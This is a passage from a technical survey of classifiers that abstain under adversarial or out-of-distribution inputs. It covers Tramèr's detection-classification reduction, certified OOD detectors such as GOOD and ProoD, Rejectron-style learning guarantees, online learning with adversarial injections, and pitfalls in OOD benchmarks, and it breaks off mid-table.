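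A classifier can return the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and abstain otherwise. To get a wrong label, an attacker has to move the input to within τ of a training example from another class. If there is one such example, at a distance of 10τ from the input, 6.4% of random lines through the input pass close enough to it in two dimensions, and 0.5% do in three. The share keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. The defence works if the classes are well separated and the features have many dimensions, but a small τ also makes the classifier abstain on more clean inputs.

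### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, reaches a less favourable conclusion for ordinary perturbations of limited size. He calls a detector robust on x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and returns either the correct label or ⊥ on everything within ε. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly perturbed input x′, the classifier works as follows:

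1. Run the detector on x′. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of x′ for an input on which it doesn't abstain, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x′. If the detector answers on x′, the answer is correct because x′ is within ε of x. If it abstains, the search will find an input within ε/2 of x′ that the detector answers on, because x is one such input. Any input the search finds is within ε of x, so its label is also correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

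The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real network. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits robustness more than computation. Adversarially trained networks can already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly, but they fail on new attacked images. A surprising claim about detection at ε therefore deserves as much scepticism as the equivalent claim about classification at ε/2.

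By this test, the claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors were too strong. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l2 perturbations of up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that size, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown how to bypass ten earlier detectors.

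CARL's results on CIFAR-10 don't raise this suspicion. With λ = 1/2, its robust accuracy at 8/255 by Tramèr's definition is between 36% and 64%, depending on how much its natural and adversarial errors overlap. This is below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached at 4/255.

Abstention still has some value, because the reduction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it abstains whenever some input within ε/2 gets a different label. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline with γ = ε/2. Results with guarantees fit this pattern closely, since a classifier reaches 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a detector reaches 37% at 8/255. Known limits on robust classifiers, including a proven tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, also carry over to detectors.

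### Why the two theorems don't conflict

Tramèr's proof requires a fixed distance metric that obeys the triangle inequality, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Balcan and colleagues study an attacker who can move an input any distance within a random subspace, so there is no distance limit to halve. A classifier that knew the subspace could search it for an accepted input and recover the correct label. A classifier that didn't know the subspace would have to search in every direction, and at unlimited distance it would find training examples of every class, so it couldn't tell which label was correct.

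Tramèr's theorem is the relevant one for attacks that change each pixel by at most a few brightness levels. The theorem of Balcan and colleagues suits changes that are large but restricted in kind, such as shifts in brightness or contrast. It also assumes that the attacker can't choose the subspace, which favours the defender.

The factor of two shrinks if the classifier has to answer on slightly perturbed images. Chen and colleagues, who exposed CCAT's sensitivity to tiny changes, count an abstention as an error if the perturbation is at most αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two labels, they prove that a classifier which abstains within a distance tε of the boundary has an error no higher than the original classifier's robust error at distance

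max( (α + t)·ε, (1 − t)·ε )

The best choice is t = (1 − α)/2, which makes this distance (1 + α)ε/2. If abstentions on perturbed images carry no penalty, α is 0 and the distance is ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. At α = 1/2 it is 0.75ε, and at α = 1 it is ε, which leaves no advantage over a classifier that always answers. The same paper's defence, which builds on this analysis, reduced the combined loss from errors and abstentions on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

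## What can be proved about an abstaining classifier?

A proof can cover perturbations that an attack might miss, but it must address a precisely stated question. Researchers have studied two very different questions. The proofs for GOOD and ProoD give an upper bound on one trained network's confidence across all small perturbations of one OOD image. The proofs for Rejectron and its successors apply to a learning procedure and allow any test inputs, however far from the training data, but they assume that the correct rule belongs to a known, limited class.

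### How intervals limit a network's output

Interval bound propagation, which Baharlouei and colleagues used to verify valid images, also works for OOD images. The range of each unit follows from the ranges of its inputs:

highest output = ReLU( W⁺·(highest inputs) + W⁻·(lowest inputs) + b )

lowest output = ReLU( W⁺·(lowest inputs) + W⁻·(highest inputs) + b )

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and b is a constant. A unit's output is highest when its positively weighted inputs are high and its negatively weighted inputs are low.

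Take an OOD image with two pixels, 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker who can change each by 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons, u and v, and two labels with logits z₁ and z₂:

| Quantity | Value for the image | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Pixel x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| v = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| z₁ − z₂ = 2u − v | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.4 |

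With two labels, a lead of g gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The network is 55.0% confident in label 2 on the original image. No allowed perturbation can give label 2 a lead of more than 0.6, so confidence in label 2 cannot rise above 64.6%.

The true maximum is 62.2%. The interval bound is higher because it combines the lowest u with the highest v. To make v = 0.6, the attacker needs the pixels (0.6, 0.5), where u is 0.1, not 0. In a deep network, this slack accumulates from layer to layer and can make the bound too loose to be useful.

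### GOOD: low confidence in a whole neighbourhood

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train networks to have tight, low bounds around outliers. They call the method GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. Let dₖⱼ be the interval bound on how far the logit of label k can lead that of label j near an outlier x′. Then for every allowed perturbation

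confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / Σⱼ exp(−dₖⱼ)

If all the dₖⱼ are zero, the bound is 1/K, and the output is uniform throughout the neighbourhood. Training minimises

E_valid[ −log p_y(x) ] + κ·E_outlier[ log(1 + a²/2) ]

where a is the largest of the dₖⱼ. The logarithm is there because early bounds can be orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. At a = 1,000 the outlier term is only 13.1, and at a = 0.1 it is 0.005. Training also raises κ and the pixel limit gradually, since it can otherwise fail altogether.

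The outliers were 50 million pictures from Tiny Images, some of which show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. To limit the harm from these, GOOD sorts the outliers in each batch by their bounds and can apply the worst-case loss to only the easiest ones. GOOD80 applies it to the easiest 80% of outliers and uses the loss without perturbations for the rest, while GOOD100 applies it to all of them.

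For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure classified a photograph of a chimpanzee as a dog with 15% confidence. A perturbation of at most 0.01 per pixel, chosen to raise that network's confidence, increased it to 100%. GOOD80's confidence was 12% on the original image and 15% on the perturbed one. The interval bound proves that no perturbation within the same limit can bring GOOD80's confidence in any label to 22.7% or more.

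To summarise many images, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a guaranteed AUROC, in which each OOD image counts with its upper bound instead of its actual confidence. The true AUROC under the worst perturbations of the OOD images lies between this figure and the one measured with an attack. All figures are in per cent:

| Valid and OOD images | Pixel limit | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
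|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | 0.3 | Outlier exposure | 99.4 | 99.9 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.3 | GOOD100 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | Outlier exposure | 95.5 | 100.0 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | GOOD100 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
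| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The guaranteed AUROC is nearly as high as the unperturbed AUROC for house numbers, but for CIFAR-10 GOOD100 guarantees only 54.2%, which is barely better than guessing. Its AUROC on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images is also well below the 84.3% of an ordinary network. ACET holds up much better than GOOD against the attack but has a guaranteed AUROC of zero. Interval bounds are useless for a network that wasn't trained with them, so the zero doesn't show that ACET is vulnerable.

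The guarantee is also weak for a digit classifier tested on handwritten letters, at 3.3%. Without perturbations, though, GOOD100 separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, even though it had never trained on letters. Its mean confidence on letters was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure.

GOOD's accuracy is close to that of an ordinary network of the same design, which classifies 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network with interval guarantees for valid images perturbed by up to 2/255 reached 71.2%. Keeping the output flat around outliers seems to reduce accuracy much less than keeping the correct label stable around valid images. However, GOOD does not protect against ID→OOD attacks.

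### ProoD: a small certified network beside a large one

GOOD's accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10 is low for that dataset because interval bounds restrict it to shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, remove the restriction by splitting the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability s(x) that the input is valid, and a label classifier of any design produces the label probabilities qₖ(x). The combined output is

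pₖ(x) = s(x)·qₖ(x) + (1 − s(x))/K

No qₖ can exceed 1, so near an outlier x′

confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·(highest s within the pixel limit)

Only the discriminator needs interval bounds. If the bounds show that s stays below 0.2 around an image of a shoe, a ten-label classifier can't be more than 28% confident, even if an attacker drives one qₖ to 100%. On unperturbed outliers, training the label classifier with outlier exposure already keeps the output close to uniform.

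In their method, ProoD, Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator with interval bounds around the outliers. They then freeze it and train the label classifier with the outlier-exposure loss on the combined output. A discriminator trained this way tends to be too cautious, which can hurt detection on unperturbed images. ProoD corrects this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit, but this weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, the 0.2 in the example becomes 0.83 and the confidence limit rises from 28% to 85%. The team chooses Δ by hand because training would keep increasing it until the guarantee was worthless.

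ProoD needs one bound per image, while GOOD needs one for every pair of labels, so ProoD's training is more stable and works for tasks with many classes. ProoD reportedly loses no accuracy and almost no ordinary OOD detection performance. The same paper also breaks two published defences with better-adapted attacks, which is a good argument for wanting a proof. Like GOOD's guarantee, ProoD's covers only perturbed OOD images.

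Making all the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative stops ReLU networks from growing confident far from the data. The discriminator's hidden ReLU units never fall below zero, so its logit can't exceed a fixed constant. If at least one of these units keeps growing as the input moves outwards, the logit goes to minus infinity, s goes to 0 and the combined output becomes uniform.

Each of these bounds holds around the image for which it is computed. The experiments suggest that an unfamiliar kind of outlier will have a low bound, but the proof does not establish this.

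### A guarantee from extreme values

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, a method that lets a trained classifier abstain without changing its weights. SPADE measures the distance from an input's features to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class, and abstains if that distance exceeds a threshold t. It sets t using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how likely rare, extreme values are from more ordinary data. SPADE fits a curve to the largest distances within each class and sets t to the distance that, according to the curve, is exceeded with a chosen small probability τ.

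The guarantee for attacks rests on the triangle inequality. Suppose the features of two classes lie at least D apart with probability 1 − τ, and a change of size ε in the image moves the features by at most Cε. An attacker starts from a training image and wants the classifier to accept the wrong class. The features then have to end up within t of that class, so they must travel at least D − t, and

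ε ≥ (D − t)/C

(The printed formula uses the threshold of the correct class, but the abstention rule calls for that of the predicted class.) With D = 1 and t = 0.4, the attack needs a perturbation of at least 0.3 when C = 2, but this bound falls to 0.003 when C = 200. Every ReLU network has some finite C, but the method does nothing to keep it small. The result also assumes that the fitted curve is right and that the classes are further apart than t. Atienza and colleagues ask whether D − t is positive at useful confidence levels.

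SPADE's protection against OOD inputs holds by definition, because SPADE defines an input as OOD if its distance is extreme under the fitted model, and it rejects such inputs. If the network gives a shoe the same features as a 7, SPADE accepts the shoe, which its theorems allow.

### Rejectron: looking for a rival that fits the training data

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study what a learner can guarantee when the test inputs can be anything. Attackers of image filters sometimes make visible changes, such as pasting large coloured rectangles over explicit images. The paper proposes an algorithm called Rejectron, which examines the unlabelled test inputs as a batch before deciding where to abstain.

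It takes n labelled training inputs, n test inputs, a tolerance ε and a class of possible classifiers with two labels:

1. Train a classifier h from the class on the training data.
2. Search the class for the rival c with the highest score, which is the share of test inputs that h still accepts and on which c disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
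3. If the score is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Because of the factor n + 1, a single disagreement with h on the training data outweighs disagreement on the whole test batch, so the best rival always agrees with h on the training data. Each repetition removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. An ordinary training program can do the search if it is given n + 1 copies of every training input with h's label and one copy of every accepted test input with the opposite label.

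Thresholds on a line make a simple class. Each classifier returns 1 if x is at least θ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the label 0, and 7, 8 and 9 have the label 1, so the true threshold lies between 3 and 7. Training happens to return θ = 5. The test batch is 2, 2.5, 4, 4.4, 4.8, 5.5, 6, 8, 8.5 and 9.5, and ε is 0.1:

| Round | Rival's θ | Test inputs in dispute | Score | Result |
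|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4, 4.4, 4.8 | 0.3 | Abstain from 3.5 up to 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.5, 6 | 0.2 | Abstain from 5 up to 6.5 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 | Stop |

The classifier now answers on five of the ten test inputs and is right on all of them, wherever the true threshold lies. If 5.5 had been the only test input between 5 and 7, the second score would have been 0.1, so Rejectron would have stopped and the classifier could have made one error.

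Rejectron needs to see the test inputs as a batch. If the true threshold is 4.5, the trained classifier is wrong on 4.8, and an attacker who notices this can send 4.8 a thousand times. A rule fixed in advance makes a thousand errors unless it happens to abstain on 4.8. Rejectron finds a rival classifier that labels all thousand copies differently, and rejects them together.

An input of 1,000 gets the answer 1, even though it is very far from the training data, because every threshold that fits the data gives that answer. Rejectron abstains when the training data don't determine the label, whether or not the input looks unfamiliar. This is close to what Taylor and colleagues wanted for the Soviet tank on a cloudy day, where "tank type" and "brightness" both fit the same photographs but give different answers.

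### What Rejectron guarantees

The bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For thresholds d is 1, because no threshold gives the label 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error rate on new inputs from the test distribution is at most 2ε and its abstention rate on new valid inputs is at most ε, where

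ε = √( 8d·ln(2n)/n ) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

For thresholds and δ = 1%, the limits with 10,000 training inputs are 19% on errors and 9.5% on abstentions. With a million inputs, they are 2.2% and 1.1%.

The proof relies on the true rule f being a possible rival that agrees with h on all the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would score above ε and Rejectron couldn't have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects new valid inputs, which come from the same distribution.

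A version of the theorem holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm, and can then replace any number of test inputs with whatever they choose. This doesn't conflict with Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification, which applies only when the perturbation is limited.

No bound is possible on how often the classifier abstains on the test inputs themselves, because it may have to reject them all if they have nothing in common with the training data. The square root is also unavoidable, since the paper proves that with arbitrary test inputs, errors and abstentions must total about √(d/n) for some classes. Ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training distribution, has an error of about d/n.

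The guarantee assumes that the class of classifiers contains the true rule, that the test inputs come in a batch, and that the optimiser always finds the best rival. If the first assumption fails, so that even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of the inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the abstention rate are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

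### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each abstention a fixed penalty α, as ATRO does, and each error a penalty of 1. Their method in effect lists every classifier that fits the training data, then chooses where to abstain to minimize the highest total penalty under any of them.

In the threshold example, a true threshold of 3.5 would make h wrong on three test inputs, and one of 6.5 would make it wrong on two others. With α = 0.1, abstaining on all five gives a total loss of 0.5, or 0.05 per test input, whatever the true threshold is. Accepting all five could give a total loss of 3. Abstaining on all five is the best choice for any α below 1/2.

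The expected cost per test input is at most

α·(distance between the training and test distributions) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n

where the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With α = 0.1, a distance of 0.1, thresholds and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.010 + 0.003 = 0.013. When the distributions are identical, the first term vanishes and the usual d/n rate returns. The method escapes Rejectron's square root because it minimises cost on the test batch directly and sets no separate limit on abstentions for valid inputs.

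The minimax rule at the start of the report requires the probability of every input under both distributions. Kalai and Kanade show that a learner can do nearly as well without knowing these probabilities. Even when an attacker alters some inputs, the classifier's loss is about what it would be if someone had marked the altered inputs and the classifier had abstained on exactly those.

### Detectron: using disagreement to raise an alarm

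Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapt the search for rivals to neural networks and decision trees. Their method, Detectron, trains a rival network g to match the labels on the training data and contradict the deployed network f on a batch of m test inputs:

Σ_train −log g_y(x) + λ·Σ_test −(1/(N − 1))·Σ_{k ≠ f(x)} log gₖ(x)

Here N is the number of labels and gₖ is the rival's probability for label k. The second term spreads the rival's probability evenly over every label except the one f chose. Like Rejectron's factor of n + 1, setting λ = 1/(m + 1) makes disagreeing with f on the whole batch count less than one correct training label. Weighting the loss also avoids copying every training input n + 1 times. Further rivals then train on the test inputs on which no earlier rival has disagreed with f.

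A flexible network can learn to disagree with f on a small batch by memorising it, even if the batch's inputs have not shifted. Detectron therefore trains a second group of networks to disagree with f on fresh valid inputs and compares the two disagreement rates. A clearly higher rate on the test batch indicates that the inputs have shifted in a way that matters for f.

The accompanying theorem covers a cleaner version of the test. Suppose the rival sees n new test inputs and n new valid ones. Without a shift, the number of disagreements is higher among the test inputs with a probability of at most

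½·(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is 25% for n = 1 and 41% for n = 10. The two groups are then interchangeable, so each comes out ahead equally often, and ties take up the rest. A higher probability proves a shift. The practical version measures disagreement on the same inputs it trained on, because it aims to work with as few as ten, and the theorem doesn't cover that. Ginsberg and colleagues found that it detected shifts better than existing tests, particularly in such small batches. Its output is a warning about the whole batch, which may lead someone to retrain the network or take it out of use.

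### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input before seeing the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the adversarial injection model for this case. In each of T rounds, an adversary either lets a natural input arrive from a fixed distribution or injects an input of its choice. The learner answers 0, 1 or ⊥ (abstain) without knowing which happened, and then sees the correct label. The learner is penalized for every error and for abstaining on natural inputs, but not for abstaining on injected ones.

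One example is a processor that predicts which way a program will branch. Predicting saves time if the prediction is right and wastes time if it is wrong, while waiting carries a penalty only on ordinary workloads.

A learner that must always answer can't learn even a threshold classifier when an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the range in which the threshold may still lie, and whichever answer the learner gives, some threshold in that range makes it wrong. This attack fails if the learner can abstain without penalty on the inputs the adversary injects.

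If the learner knows the natural distribution, it needs very few errors. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, track how much uncertainty remains with a single number. For thresholds it is

Θ = 1 + T·ρ

where ρ is the chance that the next natural input falls where the label is still open. For each input, the learner works out what Θ would become under either label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the label with the larger value, so that an error cuts Θ by at least a quarter.

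If T = 10,000 and an adversary keeps injecting the midpoint, each error halves ρ. After 14 errors, ρ is below 1/10,000, and the learner abstains at the midpoint from then on. Natural inputs land in the remaining range less than once in 10,000 rounds on average. For any class, the learner makes at most d·log(1 + T)/log(4/3) errors, which is 32 for d = 1 and T = 10,000, and at most two wrong abstentions in expectation. The original bound of Goel and colleagues grew with d² instead of d.

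### The price of not knowing the distribution

Without this knowledge, the logarithm in the bound becomes a square root. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove this in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, using a class of VC dimension 1. The inputs are nodes of a tree in which every node has √T branches. Each classifier gives the label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root and 0 to all others. The adversary divides time into about √T blocks of √T rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of the latest node on the hidden path, and exactly one child has the label 1. One block, chosen at random, consists of natural inputs and the adversary injects all the others, but the blocks look alike to the learner.

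If the learner abstains, the round was natural with probability about 1/√T. If it answers 0, the safest guess, it is wrong with the same probability, up to a constant factor, because it can't determine which child is on the path until that child appears. Either way, each round adds about 1/√T to the expected error, which comes to about √T over T rounds.

The learner can make fewer errors by accepting more wrong abstentions, but it can't keep both arbitrarily low. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces at least T^α/32 errors or T^(1−α)/2 wrong abstentions over T rounds. They also gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension d, with both totals growing roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then found a method whose errors grow as T^α and whose wrong abstentions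 grow as d·T^(1−α), and proved that no method does better by more than a constant factor. Their result assumes that the adversary fixes all the injected inputs in advance.

### When the labels can be arbitrary

All these results require that one classifier in the class gives every correct label. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) drops this requirement and lets the adversary choose the labels freely, even in response to the learner. The natural distribution is still unknown.

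The method encloses a classifier h in a bracket, which is a pair of classifiers b⁻ and b⁺ such that b⁻(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ b⁺(x) for every x. The bracket answers where b⁻ and b⁺ agree and abstains where they differ. For example, classifiers with thresholds at 7 and 3 bracket any classifier with a threshold in between, and this bracket abstains on inputs from 3 up to 7. Whenever a bracket answers, h gives the same answer, so the bracket makes no errors that h would not make.

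The algorithm works in blocks:

1. Abstain throughout the first block.
2. At the start of each later block, build a collection of brackets that encloses every classifier in the class, with no bracket abstaining on any input seen so far.
3. In each round, pick a bracket at random according to its weight and follow it.
4. Lower the weight of every bracket that would have been wrong.

The learner doesn't need to know which earlier inputs were natural. A bracket that abstains on no earlier input also abstains on no earlier natural input. Once there have been enough natural inputs, new ones rarely fall in the gap where such a bracket abstains.

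| Natural distribution | Labels | Adversary | Errors | Wrong abstentions | Result by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Follow one classifier | Reacts to the learner | d·log T | At most 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Follow one classifier | Fixed in advance | T^α | d·T^(1−α) | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Follow one classifier | Reacts to the learner | T^α | T^(1−α) | Montasser |
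| Unknown | Arbitrary | Reacts to the learner | T^((1+α)/2) more than the best classifier | T^(1−α) | Montasser |

The entries leave out constants and, in Montasser's rows, factors that depend on the class and on log T. With arbitrary labels, α = 1/3 balances the two totals at about T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a million rounds. When the labels follow one classifier, α = 1/2 gives about √T, or 1,000. The errors in the last row are relative to the best classifier in the class, so if that classifier is wrong on 30% of the inputs, the learner may be wrong on slightly more than that.

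Montasser's rates apply only to classes with suitably small sets of brackets. Linear classifiers and networks built from units that output 0 or 1 have such sets, but some classes of VC dimension 2 do not. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adversary who reacts.

### Which guarantees cover trained deep networks?

GOOD's and ProoD's bounds apply to trained networks. Anyone with the weights can compute them for a given image, and they hold regardless of how training went. SPADE's theorem applies to a deep network only if someone can bound how fast the network's features change and trusts the fitted curve.

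The guarantees of Rejectron, Kalai and Kanade, and the online methods don't carry over to the deep networks in current use. One obstacle is that a ReLU network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, which is often in the millions. If the VC dimension d and the sample size n are both a million, Rejectron's formula gives an upper bound of 1,077% on the abstention rate, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 100%.

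Optimisation is another obstacle, because gradient descent may miss the best rival. The classifier then answers where it should have abstained, with no sign of the error. The online methods avoid this by considering every bracket, but for linear classifiers in d dimensions the number of brackets grows roughly as the number of inputs to the power d, and d is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images.

These theorems also assume that every test input has a correct label. Their guarantees cover wrong answers on unfamiliar but valid objects, such as a lung scan that shows a new disease. A shoe shown to a digit classifier has no correct label. If all the classifiers that fit the training digits happened to label it a 7, Rejectron would label it a 7 too.

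## How should an abstaining classifier be tested?

The bounds of GOOD and ProoD cover small changes to one OOD image at a time, so most of the evidence about an abstaining classifier has to come from experiments. The source of the OOD images, the method for setting the threshold and the target of the attack can each make a poor classifier look excellent in these experiments.

### The standard protocol

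*OpenOOD* (2022) introduced a common benchmark that divides OOD test images into two groups. Near-OOD images differ from valid images only in what they show, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, revised the benchmark and gave each set of images a single role. These are the roles when CIFAR-10 is the valid set:

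| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| Training, valid | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Training outliers | TIN597, photographs from 597 ImageNet classes |
| Choosing settings, valid | 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Choosing settings, OOD | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs from 20 classes |
| Test, valid | 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Test, near-OOD | CIFAR-100 and the other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| Test, far-OOD | MNIST digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 scenes |

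The two tuning sets are included because many methods have settings to choose, such as a noise level or a weight in the loss. Several earlier papers tuned these settings on the test images, which makes their results too optimistic.

When ImageNet's thousand classes are the valid set, it is hard to say which subjects count as near, so the benchmark groups the OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing methods. An extended version of the test also counts blurred, redrawn and resampled ImageNet pictures as valid, because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. All the methods did much worse on this version.

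Zhang and colleagues trained three networks per method and averaged AUROC (%) within each group:

| Valid images | Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, plain confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, plain confidence | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary, plain confidence | 83.3 | 90.1 |
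| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 |

For CIFAR-100, the far group was harder than the near group, so the labels "near" and "far" don't always match the difficulty.

The benchmark also includes VOS, whose results on photographs were in dispute. With CIFAR-10 as the valid set, VOS reached 87.7% on near-OOD and 90.8% on far-OOD images, almost the same as the energy score without generated outliers, at 87.6% and 91.2%. MixOE reached 88.7% and 91.9%, worse than outlier exposure, although it had done better than outlier exposure at spotting unknown birds and cars.

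### What can leak into the test

A leak is a clue that helps the classifier during the test but won't be available when it is used. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers and the test outliers shared some classes, so a network could learn to recognise those classes, which is ordinary classification.

The same photograph can also appear in both the training outliers and the test set. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, the collection that supplied training outliers for outlier exposure, ATOM and GOOD. Unless researchers first remove the CIFAR-100 test images from that collection, a network trained on it and tested on CIFAR-100 may have been trained on some of the test images.

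The opposite mistake is to leave objects the classifier was trained to recognise among the OOD test images, so that it is penalised for classifying them correctly. Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures for this reason. They also left out two popular test sets of resized photographs, because resizing had left visible artefacts that a network can use to reject the pictures regardless of what they show.

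A subtler leak comes from the source of the images. TIN597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both come from ImageNet, whereas the CIFAR photographs don't. A network could therefore learn to reject anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet picture. Consistent with this, outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection by 6.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 8.0 for CIFAR-100, but by only 1.5 points when the valid images also came from ImageNet and the network couldn't use the source to tell them from the outliers. The larger images and different classes could also explain the smaller gain. A simple precaution is to report each OOD set separately and note which ones share a source with the training outliers.

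Pretraining is another possible source of leakage. CLIP learned from a huge number of web images, and it is hard to rule out that they included the "unknown" classes of a test.

### What AUROC and FPR95 hide

Two classifiers can have the same AUROC and behave completely differently in use. Suppose each scores 1,000 digits and 1,000 shoes:

- Classifier A gives 100 shoes higher scores than any digit, and the other 900 shoes lower scores than any digit.
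- Classifier B gives 100 digits lower scores than any shoe, and the other 900 digits higher scores than any shoe.

In both cases, the digit scores higher in 90% of the pairs, so both have an AUROC of 90%. The number of shoes they accept depends on the threshold:

| Threshold accepts | Shoes accepted by A | Shoes accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of digits | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% of digits | 100 | 0 |

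To accept 95% of digits, B has to accept half of its low-scoring digits, and since every shoe scores higher than those, it accepts every shoe too. If B accepted only 90% of digits, it would reject every shoe. A performs the same at both thresholds. FPR95 measures performance only at the 95% threshold, so it doesn't show how much B would improve by rejecting another 5% of digits.

The original outlier-exposure experiments used a reversed FPR95, the percentage of valid inputs a classifier rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. By this definition, A scores 100%, because it has to reject every digit to catch more than 900 shoes, and B scores 10%. The two definitions therefore rank A and B in opposite orders. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found that researchers use the same name for both definitions,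 sometimes without stating which one they mean. OpenOOD v1.5 uses the reversed one.

### Setting the threshold in advance

Another problem with the reversed definition is that the threshold depends on the OOD test set. Testing on house numbers and then on textures gives two thresholds, each fitted to images that are supposed to be new to the classifier. A deployed system has one threshold, which someone must choose before the first unfamiliar input arrives.

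Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with one threshold set to reject 5% of valid images. One used ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017. ODIN changes each input slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, softens the output with a temperature, and uses the largest probability as the score. The other, SNGP, tracks how far an input's features lie from the training data.

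| OOD images | ODIN: AUROC (%) | ODIN: accepted (%) | SNGP: AUROC (%) | SNGP: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
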